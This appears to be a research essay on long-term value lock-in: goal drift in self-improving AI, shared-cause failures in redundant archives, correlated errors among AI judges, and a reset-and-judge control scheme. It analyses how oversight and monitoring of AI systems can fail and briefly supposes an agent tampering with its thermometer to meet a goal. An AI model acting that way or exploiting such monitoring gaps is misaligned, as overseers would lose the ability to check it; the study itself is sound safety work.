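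The number of changes matters as much as the failure rate. A billion changes over a billion years is one a year, but a civilisation that had made every major invention might need far fewer. If it made a thousand changes and then stopped, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would give it a 99% chance of success. The formula also treats every failure as final. If an independent checker examined each change before it took effect and missed only 1 bad change in 100,000, a failure rate of 1 in a million would become 1 in 100 billion. This requires that the checker not be prone to missing the kinds of mistakes the system makes, which is hard to ensure if the two have similar designs.

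Goals might also shift slightly with every change instead of failing all at once. Suppose each change moves them by a millionth of the distance that would matter. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and after a billion changes the goals have typically moved about 3% of that distance. If every shift goes the same way, they have moved a thousand times the distance that would matter. In either case, a system that checks each version only against the one before would approve every step. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the movement, as long as the checker could still tell what the original goals required.

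Yudkowsky recommends that a system prove that each change keeps its goals. If it could, a few shared risks would mostly replace the separate risk of each change. For example, the method of proof might be unsound, or the formal statement of the goals might leave out part of what they mean. If there were an 80% chance that the method and the statement were both right, the chance of success would be about 80% whether the system made one change or a billion. Yudkowsky says only that such a system has a "non-zero chance" of working if its makers get everything else right.

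Tomasik thinks these proofs would be extremely difficult, since AGI would most plausibly come from learning systems, which people often can't interpret. Like Waser, he suspects a fundamental trade-off between how easily one can prove things about a system and how freely it can learn. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment, uses the name "Vingean reflection" for a related difficulty, in which a less intelligent system has to decide whether to approve a more intelligent successor. AI systems with rivals may also accept less reliable goal preservation in return for faster improvement, but a dominant institution could take its time or forbid further improvement altogether.

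Another safeguard is to have a person approve every big decision. Tomasik doubts that this person would understand enough to have a sensible opinion, since voters already struggle to judge which policies would achieve what they want. The AI systems in his example fill a galaxy, think extremely fast and know vastly more science and philosophy than any human could. In such a civilisation, the approval rule could last indefinitely without giving the person any real control.

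### Drift in who holds influence

The values that guide events can change even if nobody's own values do. Hanson traces what happens in any region to the preferences of the actors there, the power each has, and physical limits. In a 2018 post that Tomasik quotes, he distinguishes several sources of change. Internal drift is change within an individual, as when a person matures or learns. Cultural drift is a shift that many individuals share. Influence drift is change in how much power each individual has.

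Hanson allows that engineers might build competitive AI systems whose values are small, modular, redundantly stored and insulated from the rest of the system. Such systems might have much less internal and cultural drift than humans do. He still expects their values to drift through changes in influence and through competition. Error-correcting codes can't prevent this drift because it doesn't come from errors in the stored values.

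In a simple model, influence can shift greatly by chance. Two blocs with different, permanently fixed values start with equal wealth, and each bloc's wealth fluctuates independently by about 10% a year around the same trend. Neither has an advantage, so each bloc's expected share is always half. But the chance that one of them owns more than 99% of the total wealth is about 0.1% after a century, 30% after 1,000 years, 75% after 10,000 and 97% after a million.

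In 2014 Christiano proposed a reason to expect more stability. Machines might adopt their owners' values more faithfully than children adopt their parents' or employees adopt their bosses'. More of the world's new wealth would also come from returns on investment instead of wages paid to people with other values. Someone who owned a share of the world's resources could then keep that share as the total grew. Christiano said he didn't think this was too likely to be true. A reader, Niel Bowerman, pointed out that investment returns vary, so individual shares would still change. Christiano agreed that his argument implied only that shares would be "static in expectation". Everyone could in principle prevent this variation by holding the same fund of all the world's assets, but Tomasik doubts that everyone would, and some investments, such as those in very young companies, are hard to make through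 a fund.

Tomasik also questions whether property rights would last, because many seemingly robust political institutions have fallen, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. Whether a group loses power often depends on its values. Other countries may band together against a state that is close to dominating them, and Germany lost the Second World War partly because other countries opposed the values of its regime. Christiano granted that if 10% of people held some value, everyone else might coordinate to eliminate it, and that machine intelligence wouldn't change this.

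Unlike random movement in influence, competition pushes in one direction. If a group's resources grow faster than everyone else's by a small fraction s each year, the ratio of its resources to theirs grows by a factor of exp(st) over t years. A group that starts with a millionth of all resources and grows 0.1% a year faster will own half of them after about 14,000 years and 99% after about 18,000. Over a billion years, an advantage of 1 part in 70 million a year would take it from a millionth to a half.

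These results assume that growth continues to depend on what the group values. Agents with very different final goals might all adopt the same winning strategy and put off their other aims, so selection would have few differences in behavior to act on. Selection would then depend on whether protecting those aims took enough resources to slow growth.

In his review, Hanson accuses MacAskill of confusing two routes to stable values. An immortal power might take over the world and impose its values, or competition might make the fittest values the most common. So competition could lead a civilisation to settle on values that nobody chose, instead of producing endless change. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, that would be lock-in only if it had been uncertain beforehand which values would win.

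The main reply to these arguments is that a dominant institution has no competitors. In passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says that if one value system became dominant worldwide, values would have one less reason to change without conflict and competition. Hanson objects that immortality doesn't produce dominance. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Hanson thinks the only remotely adequate route to dominance in MacAskill's book is "foom", in which a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he has long been sceptical of that. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

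Finnveden concedes that rivalry among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, and claims only a non-trivial probability that a dominant institution will exist. The arguments about influence and selection are therefore mainly about whether lock-in will happen, and much less about how long a dominant institution could last once it existed. They would still apply inside such an institution if its departments had different aims and competed for budgets. Hanson also accepts that central control is possible. He warns that giving authorities enough power to limit competition, even to make time for moral reflection, would risk fixing values much sooner than competition would.

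### Arguments that exploit a flaw

A civilisation can also abandon its purpose while believing that it has kept it. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined one that had locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. It fills space with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems then finds an apparently convincing argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The civilisation adopts the design because a widespread flaw in its reasoning makes the argument persuasive, but the design produces something other than pleasure. This happens without any data corruption or takeover by a rival, and the founding documents remain unchanged.

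Locking in one design of hedonium might not help. That design could already be badly flawed, and a different mistaken argument could still mislead the civilisation. In the reader's example, an AI system becomes convinced that it can increase total hedonium through acausal trade, a kind of bargaining between agents who can't communicate but can reason about each other's choices. If the argument is wrong, the civilisation gives something up and gets nothing in return.

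The more arguments a civilisation considers, the more errors it will fail to catch. If one argument in a million is wrong but convincing enough to fool every reviewer, a billion arguments will include about a thousand of these. Acting on whichever argument has the largest predicted gain increases the risk, because the predicted gain from a false argument can exceed that from any true one.

Finnveden broadly agrees that a civilisation which keeps thinking about its values can't be sure where its thinking will lead. It could take precautions, such as repeating the reasoning under many conditions and asking many people and AI systems to review it. His best guess is that a competent civilisation aiming for correctness would probably succeed, at least where there is a well-defined correct answer. He is more pessimistic about one that is strongly attached to its current views. But review gives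 little protection if every reviewer has the same flaw.

He also said a civilisation could avoid the danger by being "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would develop technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He called this a bad idea, but it would be enough for his claim that lock-in is feasible. The reader doubted that anyone could halt philosophy without also halting technology, since new technology often raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely. The reader also thought feasibility was the less interesting question. If the only workable method of lock-in loses 99% of the universe's potential value, most people would want to know that before hearing that the method works.

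Philosophers have produced arguments that could test an AI system in this way. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the claim that natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs to help them survive, whether or not those beliefs were true, and conclude that people should give many of them up. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose using these arguments as test cases for alignment. They think a system that becomes unaligned in response to one is probably susceptible to other alignment failures. If a debunking argument is sound, though, a system that changed its values in response would have reasoned correctly, and its founders would still have lost the values they meant to preserve.

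### Effects that the checker doesn't model

Remmelt, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that no combination of workable methods for keeping an AI system aligned can ensure long-term safety. He reasons that any such method is a form of error correction, because it has to take in signals, compare them with an internal reference, and send out corrections. It can therefore deal only with effects that it detects or simulates, and he says a learning system in a complex environment also has effects that its controllers can't detect.

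This follows if "ensure" means an absolute guarantee, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only a high probability of success over at least millions of years. To refute them, Remmelt would need to show that unmodelled effects have a substantial chance of changing the system's goals, and that these changes would build up without the checker ever being able to detect them. Many controllers work without modelling what disturbs them. A majority vote restores a flipped bit whether heat or a cosmic ray flipped it, and a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. But a checker does need a reference for the thing it protects and a way to measure departures from it. Remmelt's claim is therefore strongest where neither exists, for example when a system has to apply its goals to a situation unlike any its founders considered.

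Shulman concedes to Remmelt that error-correcting codes don't cover every change that could come from learning, though they allow the same programs to remain available for eons and to evaluate later changes. He thinks learned changes could be stable for other reasons. Remmelt sees a contradiction in a space probe that is adaptable enough to found new civilisations yet compares its new code with the original. But the probe could carry an unaltered copy of an early mind to judge the new code, and the copy could approve changes without requiring an exact match. The copy would have to understand the new code, which becomes harder the more the rest of the probe has learned.

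The probes come from an older proposal by Shulman, in which they colonise space as fast as possible and begin producing welfare only at the end. Remmelt's correspondent Forrest doubts that the final instruction would survive that long, that the probes would reliably recognise when to follow it, or that it would have much effect on a vast body of code optimised for expansion. He compares the instruction to one ordinary person trying to direct 100,000 people all yelling at each other in an auditorium. Error correction resolves only the first doubt, by preserving the instruction's text. But if the probes copied the rest of their code just as exactly, they would be as likely to obey at the end of the journey as at the start, so Forrest's objection is stronger if the code changes along the way.

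Remmelt expects that designs able to mutate will become better at using resources and multiplying than designs that check for errors. A single defecting group could launch a mutating design and eventually overrun the others. This selection argument depends on whether mutation gives an advantage, which Remmelt questions in passing. Finnveden suggests that random errors might instead weaken a civilisation by splitting it into squabbling factions, much as cancer harms a body.

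### What past change implies

Values have changed a great deal. Tomasik points out that modern sexual behaviour and irreligion might horrify a medieval peasant, and that early Christians would probably consider many liberal forms of Christianity heretical. Hanson says the historical trend resembles a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far values can drift. If values can vary in many ways, such a walk is also unlikely to return to its starting point. A random walk on a grid is certain to return in one or two dimensions, but in three the chance is about 34%, and it falls further as dimensions are added.

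Steady trends are no more reliable for predicting the future. Tomasik invents an example in which a small mammal, 50 million years ago, studies its ancestors and finds that their tails have been growing longer. It might predict that tails will keep lengthening indefinitely. He thinks people may make the same mistake when they predict a compassionate future from a few centuries of widening moral concern.

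He extends this into what he calls a generalised Copernican principle. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, and it would be very surprising if humans in the 21st century had the values that lasted for billions more. He compares believing that we do to believing that you are the smartest person alive, since almost everyone who believes that is wrong.

MacAskill in effect replies that the causes of past change may run out. The Copernican principle gives his view a low starting probability but does not rule it out. Suppose that lock-in happens in one of the roughly 3,000 centuries of human existence so far, and that each is equally likely at the outset. If we then saw evidence a thousand times more likely to appear in the century of lock-in than in any other, the probability for this century would rise to about 25%. The prospect of copying minds exactly might be such evidence, because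 no earlier generation had it. Tomasik would put the burden of proof on those who say that this time is different.

His principle also concerns the separate question of whose values last. Tomasik accepts that a later civilisation may fix its goals permanently, but he expects so much drift before then that those goals could be almost completely alien to people today. In the 2018 post, Hanson likewise allows that people may someday be able to coordinate to stop values from drifting, but he doubts that they are close enough to consider it now. The delay matters to anyone who hopes to influence the far future by promoting particular values. Supporting an existing value today raises its expected influence later if existing values merely gain and lose influence at random. Tomasik argues that this reasoning no longer works if new values replace most of the existing ones within 1,000 years.

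## Do copies fail independently?

Finnveden estimates that a petabyte of data could survive a billion years, based on multiplying together the 0.1% daily risk of loss at each of five sites. This calculation is correct only if a loss at one site doesn't make losses at the others more likely. An earthquake in Chile won't damage a disk in Norway, but a mistaken delete command could erase the copies in both places if the same script manages them.

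The case for lock-in applies the same multiplication to judgement as to storage. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could eliminate effectively random drift by asking many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge a decision and following the majority. Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

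### The beta-factor model

Engineers have studied shared failures for half a century because the safety of reactors and chemical plants depends on backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading this work and date the first guideline to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The simplest tool, the beta-factor model, splits each unit's failures into a share β that comes from causes affecting every unit at once and a share 1 − β that affects only that unit.

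Suppose an archive has n sites, each of which loses its copy with probability p on any given day, and operators replace lost copies within the day. The daily chance of losing everything is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Adding sites quickly shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. If 1% of the losses at Finnveden's sites were shared, βp would be 1 in 100,000 a day. A single site would last 2.7 years on average, two sites about 250 years, and three about 270. More sites would add practically nothing. With five sites, the average life depends almost entirely on shared losses.

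| Share of losses that strike all five sites | Average life | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | almost 0 |
| 1% | 270 years | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 million years | almost 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.7 billion years | 69% |
| 3 in 100 billion | 88 billion years | 99% |
| None | 2.7 trillion years | 99.96% |

A 99% chance of lasting a billion years therefore requires a shared portion below about 3 in 100 billion, while an even chance of lasting a million years requires only that it be below about 2 in a million.

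The share β can mislead, because the archive's life depends on how often shared losses happen and hardly at all on how they compare with local ones. If operators halved the number of local accidents without changing the shared ones, β would roughly double, but the archive would last at least as long. Finnveden deliberately chose a high rate of local losses, so the 270-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Whatever the local rate, shared losses must average no more than about one per 100 billion years for the archive to have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years.

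### Shared failures in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants keep some of the best records of how often backups fail together. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) analyses a database maintained by Idaho National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The database covers pumps, valves, diesel generators, batteries and other safety equipment, and its common-cause failures include cases in which components degrade without failing outright.

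Experience from 1997 to 2015 implies that about 2% of failure events in a group of two components disable both. In a group of three, about 0.5% disable all three, and in a group of four, about 0.25% disable all four. Adding a third component cuts the share of events that disable the whole group by a factor of more than four, but adding a fourth only about halves it. If each component failed independently 1% of the time, each addition would cut that share by a factor of more than a hundred.

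A rate of 0.25% is about 80 million times too high for the billion-year archive. Archive sites on different continents should do better than four pumps in one plant, which often share a manufacturer, maintenance crew and surroundings. But the database leaves out failures that start in equipment outside the components themselves. It wouldn't include a power cut that stopped four working pumps, even though an archive would have to count the equivalent event as a failure.

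Two features of the record favour the optimists. The shares in the 1997–2015 data are about half those in the 1991–2005 data, so they aren't fixed. Most shared failures also leave something working. In groups of four, about seven events disable two or three components for each one that disables all four. An institution that investigated each partial failure and removed its cause could reduce its risk of shared failure over time. It would still need some luck at the beginning, because on these figures the first shared failure in a group of four has about a one in eight chance of disabling everything.

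### Hidden faults in storage

Finnveden assumed that somebody notices every lost copy at once and replaces it within a day. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, built a model without that assumption. They distinguish visible faults, such as a crashed disk, from latent ones, such as a decayed bit or a file in a format that no surviving program can read. Repair of a visible fault starts immediately, but a latent fault goes unrepaired until somebody looks for it.

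They consider data with two copies, which is lost if the second copy fails before anyone has repaired the first. When latent faults are the main problem, the average time to data loss is approximately

α L² / (D + R)

where L is the average time before a copy develops a latent fault, D is the time it takes to detect the fault, and R is the time it takes to repair it. The factor α measures correlation. It equals 1 if faults are independent, and is smaller if one fault makes the next come sooner.

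In their worked example, a disk develops a latent fault once in 32 years on average. If nobody checks for faults, a pair of disks holding the same data also lasts about 32 years on average and has a 79% chance of losing data within 50 years. The second copy adds almost no protection because by the time anyone discovers the first fault, the other disk has probably developed one too. Reading through every copy three times a year raises the average life to 6,129 years and lowers the 50-year risk to 0.8%. Setting α to 0.1, a value from earlier research, reduces the average life to 613 years and raises the risk to 7.8%.

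Baker and colleagues think an α of 0.1 may be far too optimistic. If a bug in the recovery software tends to cause a second fault soon after the first, α could be as low as 2 in a million. Plausible values therefore span more than five orders of magnitude. They also admit that a single multiplier vastly simplifies how faults correlate.

Even so, their model is kinder to lock-in than the beta-factor model. For r copies whose faults are all quickly visible, they estimate the average life as

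M (αM / R)^(r−1)

where M is the average time before a copy fails. Each extra copy multiplies the life by αM/R. Their example disk fails about once in 160 years, and a repair takes 20 minutes, so each extra copy multiplies the life by about 4 million if failures are independent. At the lowest value of α, it still multiplies the life by ten. Ten copies would then last 160 billion years on average, which is enough for the billion-year archive.

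The two models differ because they describe different kinds of correlation. In the storage formula, one failure hastens the next by a fixed factor, so there is always some chance of a repair between failures. The beta-factor model includes events that leave no copy to repair from. The possibility of such an event, however rare, therefore defeats the case for cheap preservation, while correlation alone does not.

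Many of the real cases that Baker and colleagues describe are closer to the second kind. The attack of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York. Its backup across a river took over as planned, but chaos in the streets kept the staff away, and eventually the backup couldn't keep running unattended. In a farm of 368 disks at Berkeley, a single power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts over six months. If every copy uses the same encryption key, losing the key makes them all useless, and an administrator with authority over every copy can destroy them all by mistake.

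In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2010), a computer scientist at Stanford's libraries who worked on that model, later examined what manufacturers and researchers claim about large storage systems. One simulation estimated that a ten-petabyte system would run for about 1,400 years on average before losing any data. It assumed that disks fail independently and that the software has no bugs. All the measurements Rosenthal knew of contradicted the first assumption, and every study of storage software had found bugs that could lose data. The simulation also left out operator error, which reportedly caused three quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years. Rosenthal concludes that such models estimate the minimum rate of loss.

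These failures come from ordinary organisations with limited budgets. A rich institution run by AGI could avoid many of them, and might make far fewer operator errors. But if its operators were all copies of one system, the remaining errors would be more likely to occur at every site.

### Chips that miscalculate

Voting among copies also relies on processors, some of which give wrong answers without signaling an error. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty processor cores in every several thousand machines. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, published the same year, Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced missing files to a processor that raised 1.1 to the power of 53 and got 0 instead of 156, a result the software used as a file size. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*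 (2023), Shaobu Wang and colleagues found that about 3.6 in 10,000 processors were defective in this way, based on a study of more than a million processors at Alibaba.

Most of this favors redundancy. If 3.6 in 10,000 machines are faulty and an operator picks three at random, the chance that two of them are faulty is about 4 in 10 million. To outvote the third, both would also have to make the same mistake on the same calculation. A vote among separate machines should therefore catch nearly all such errors.

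A check won't catch an error that the checker repeats. One of Google's faulty cores encrypted data wrongly, but its decryption error exactly undid its encryption error. A test that encrypted and decrypted a file on that core would have passed, but decrypting the file on any other machine would have produced gibberish. A design flaw causes the same problem on a larger scale. Intel's early Pentium chips had an error in a table used for division, so they all gave the same slightly wrong answer for certain pairs of numbers. A vote among five of those chips would have accepted that answer unanimously.

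Quantum computing experiments have directly measured how errors change as redundancy increases. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2023) reports Google Quantum AI's tests of repetition codes, which spread one bit over many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. As the codes grew to 25 qubits, errors fell exponentially at first and then levelled off at about 1.7 per million cycles. A single burst, probably from a high-energy particle striking the chip, caused most of the remaining errors.

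The group then redesigned the chip to resist such impacts. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reported that larger codes reached much lower error rates before the rates levelled off again. This time the limit came from correlated bursts of errors about once an hour, or once in 3 billion cycles, and the researchers didn't yet know what caused them.

These results give both sides some support. Better engineering lowered the floor by a factor of several thousand in under two years, but once the known cause was under control, an unknown one set the new limit. The experiments are weak evidence of an archive's actual failure rate, since qubits are far more fragile than ordinary memory and all of them sat on one chip. They do show the pattern that the beta-factor model predicts, in which extra copies help a great deal until rare shared events account for nearly all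 the remaining failures.

### Programs and judges that share mistakes

One way to guard against a shared design flaw is to have several teams write the same program separately. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

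Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once. Although the programmers hadn't copied from each other, they had tended to go wrong on the same difficult cases.

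A little algebra explains why separate work doesn't guarantee separate failures. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, which is higher for some inputs than for others, and let p be its average over all inputs. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the average of q², which is

p² + Var(q)

where Var(q) is the variance of q. Only if every input were equally hard would the variance be zero and the programs fail independently. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hard, each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs, and none fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 10,000. Independence predicts that two will fail together on 1 in 100 million, but they actually do so on 1 in 100,000.

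In that example, each extra program still divides the chance that all of them fail together by ten. The benefit stops if some inputs make every program fail, perhaps because the specification is wrong. Knight and Leveson used students and a single problem, so their factor of ten doesn't carry over to other software. But their result shows that we can't assume programs fail independently just because their programmers worked separately.

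AI judges might share even more errors. Copies of one AI system that receive the same input will make the same systematic mistakes, so voting among them removes little except random variation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose giving the copies different backgrounds, which helps with errors that depend on what a copy has recently learned but not with flaws that every copy has had since training.

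Judges from different developers would be more varied, but recent evidence suggests they would still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures.

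In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models that graded other models' answers favoured models similar to themselves.

Some of the shared errors may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is counted as making the same error, and this will affect the best models most. The models also learned from heavily overlapping text. An institution could avoid this by training its judges on separate material, but nobody knows how much that would help. Judges that must apply the same founding values have to learn some of the same material, and a misunderstanding of that material would affect them all.

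### Ways of keeping copies apart

Baker and colleagues recommend auditing copies frequently, separating them by location, administrator and organisation, and using different hardware and software for each. These measures work against different causes of failure, and each has gaps.

Keeping copies far apart is the most reliable protection against fires, floods and local wars, but it doesn't protect them from a faulty command, which can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second.

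Different designs protect against flaws like the one in the Pentium, though Knight and Leveson's programmers still made some of the same mistakes. The sites also need a common format and repair procedure so that they can read each other's data and replace lost copies. A flaw in that procedure could spread damage from one site to the rest.

Staggering updates gives operators time to find a flaw before it reaches every copy. If they install new software at one site and wait six months before the next, they lose only one copy to a bug that appears in that time. Some flaws, however, appear only on a particular date or in a particular situation. Many older computers count time in seconds with a 32-bit number that will overflow on 19 January 2038. Even if operators had installed such software at different sites years apart, it would still fail at every site in the same second.

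Frequent audits shorten the time a latent fault stays hidden, which made the greatest difference in the storage model. But a system that can inspect every copy and overwrite those it flags as damaged could itself cause many copies to fail together. Keeping some copies offline limits what the system can reach but makes those copies harder to inspect. Baker and colleagues point out that checking tapes is a significant source of correlated faults, since people mishandle them and reading wears them out. Insiders can also attack offline copies, and the damage may go unnoticed for longer.

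For a locked-in institution, the hardest part of making copies independent is probably putting them under separate control. A library can give copies to ten organisations that don't answer to one another, so that no single person can delete them all. A locked-in institution needs a way to make all its parts follow the same goals, and whoever controls that mechanism can change every part at once. Dividing control among independent custodians would make a shared failure less likely, but the custodians might come to disagree about what the founding values require, which makes a split more likely.

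Rosenthal adds that all of this gets harder as an archive grows, because the same money buys fewer copies, fewer kinds of storage can hold the data, and audits happen less often. Lock-in may largely avoid that problem, since a constitution and a few stored minds could be tiny compared with everything else a rich civilisation keeps.

All these remedies are worth having, and together they could make shared losses much rarer. But designers can only guard against shared causes of failure that they have thought of. Google's quantum group didn't know about the hourly bursts until it had dealt with larger errors that hid them.

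### Could anyone measure such a rate?

Rosenthal shows how quickly testing becomes impractical, even with independent errors and a modest target. His target is a 50% chance that a petabyte survives a century undamaged. If bits decay independently, like radioactive atoms, each bit must have a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. To check this, one could watch a thousand such systems for a year. If they just met the target, only a handful would lose even one bit, and the comparison of all the data with the originals would need to have less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of any error. A 99% chance of survival over a billion years would require a half-life about 700 million times longer.

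A product with a long average life can still lose data early. Rosenthal cites a manufacturer's claim that its product would last an average of 2.4 million years before losing data. That average would hold even if three out of ten machines lost data in their first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million. No one has observed a machine for that long, so such figures come from models and depend on the models' assumptions about independence.

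Measuring the shared portion directly is no easier. By a standard statistical rule, if n failures have occurred and none was shared, we can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/n. Confirming a share below 3 in 100 billion therefore takes about 100 billion failures, none of them shared. A five-site archive with Finnveden's failure rate would have about two failures a year, so that many failures would take about 55 billion years.

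Even in the nuclear industry, which has recorded failures for decades, shared failures can be so scarce that estimates of how often they happen depend heavily on which plants are counted. Only five American pressurised-water reactors have two or more of a certain type of steam-driven emergency pump. From 2006 to 2020, these pumps had no shared failures and at most one separate failure in each category, so Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates for them barely differ from the average for all equipment. An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly included plants with only one such pump, which can't have a shared failure of this kind. For pumps that failed to start, correcting the mistake more than tripled the estimated proportion of failures that were shared, from about 0.6% to 2%.

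Running many archives in parallel would speed up the count, and a million of them could accumulate 100 billion failures in about 55,000 years. But if they were all on Earth, or all used the same software, one event could destroy the entire experiment. The archives would count as separate trials only if they failed independently, which is what the experiment was supposed to establish.

Engineers could also work out the risk of shared failure without waiting for failures, by listing everything that might affect all the sites, estimating a rate for each item, and adding up the rates. This works well for physical dangers whose frequency geologists and astronomers can estimate from the past, but badly for flaws in new software or new minds, which have no long record and which engineers may leave off the list.

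Shared losses could still be rare. An institution could have a hazard of one in 100 billion years without being able to prove it, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that trillion-year stability is more likely than not, leaving aside alien civilisations. That claim doesn't require such proof, but the engineering formulas can't justify much more confidence. If we are only 90% sure that a design has no shared flaw that would destroy it within a million years, we should give the institution at most a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, however many sites it has, until we learn more about the design.

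### Evidence that would settle the point

Operators of large archives could provide useful evidence by publishing how many copies each failure reaches, as the nuclear industry does for its components, along with what those copies had in common. If the share of failures that reach every copy keeps falling by a similar factor with each additional well-separated site, cheap preservation becomes more credible. If that share levels off, more sites won't help. The nuclear figures for two, three and four components lean towards levelling off, but they come from equipment inside single plants.

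Researchers could train each AI judge in a panel on separate data with different methods, give the panel questions whose answers have been carefully checked, and count the unanimous mistakes. The most important findings would be whether those mistakes become rarer as the panel grows, and whether that remains true for more capable models. The results from 2025 suggest that capability makes the problem worse, but nobody designed those models to differ.

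A dominant institution would also have to show that it can act as one body without any person, program or key that can alter every copy. Engineers could test a small version by asking attackers, including AI systems, to corrupt all its sites at once. A single success would reveal a common cause of failure. If skilled attackers repeatedly failed, that would be reassuring about the coming decades, but far from evidence about a billion years.

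## Can checks and resets keep working systems to their original goals?

An institution can come to pursue different goals even if it preserves its founders' instructions perfectly and runs every program without a fault. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that error correction doesn't prevent changes that come from processing new facts correctly.

The three writers think AI systems might change less than people do. Hunger, ageing, social pressure and new arguments change what people want, probably because such changes were useful to their ancestors. Engineers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could remove or weaken these causes. Drift might then be extremely rare, but the writers can't be confident of that, so they describe how an institution could keep its goals even if individual systems sometimes lost theirs.

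### Goals whose terms stop applying

Most goals refer to things in the world, such as people, votes or weapons, so they depend on some model of what the world contains, which computer scientists call an ontology. A system that learns may have to replace its ontology, and a goal stated in the old terms may then have no clear meaning. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

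His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its new model may not include them at all. The file that holds the goal hasn't changed, but the agent can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy it.

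Engineers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it. An agent whose goal was a reading of 20 degrees could achieve it by tampering with the thermometer.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Suppose the old goal gives each state r of the old model a value U₀(r). If φ(r | s) is the probability that state s of the new model corresponds to state r of the old one, the translated value of s is

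U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U₀(r)

A program finds φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map his program found matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle places. The right-hand end keeps its full value and every other place has none, as most people would expect.

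The same map gives a more debatable result for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third place from the left, the fourth place of the longer corridor would have full value and the third place about half. That is correct only if the founders meant "one step from the right-hand end" rather than "two steps from the left-hand end". Both descriptions fit the same place in a corridor of four, so nobody can tell from the old model which they meant.

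De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and large models require too much computation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite his paper as describing an especially difficult case of drift, and they rely on stored minds to interpret the goal. A stored founder could say which place in the corridor she had meant. But if a constitution gives each person one vote, and people later learn to make a thousand copies of themselves overnight, she may have no earlier opinion about whether each copy should get a vote.

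### The reset-and-judge scheme

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose reducing the power of systems that have been learning for a long time and giving more power to systems that have changed little. Their scheme has six main steps.

1. The institution stores its goal as one or more minds. When an unclear or important case comes up, it starts fresh copies, which have learned nothing since the founding.
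2. It tells the copies only what they need to know to judge the case. Different copies get different summaries, with the evidence and arguments in different orders, and some advise on how to brief the others.
3. The copies compare their views, and the institution can follow the majority.
4. It often resets ordinary workers to a state it has tested thoroughly.
5. Some workers have to remember a lot to do their jobs. Systems that have learned less supervise these workers and keep retesting their loyalty.
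6. If some argument or fact keeps dividing the judges, the institution picks an option that is safe, even if it isn't the best. It then builds simple AI systems to recognise that input and keep the others away from it.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill recommends a similar check, in which the original AI system returns to examine later ones. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. The comparison also suggests why one stored mind may not be enough, since by 1791 Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether the Constitution they had defended together allowed a national bank.

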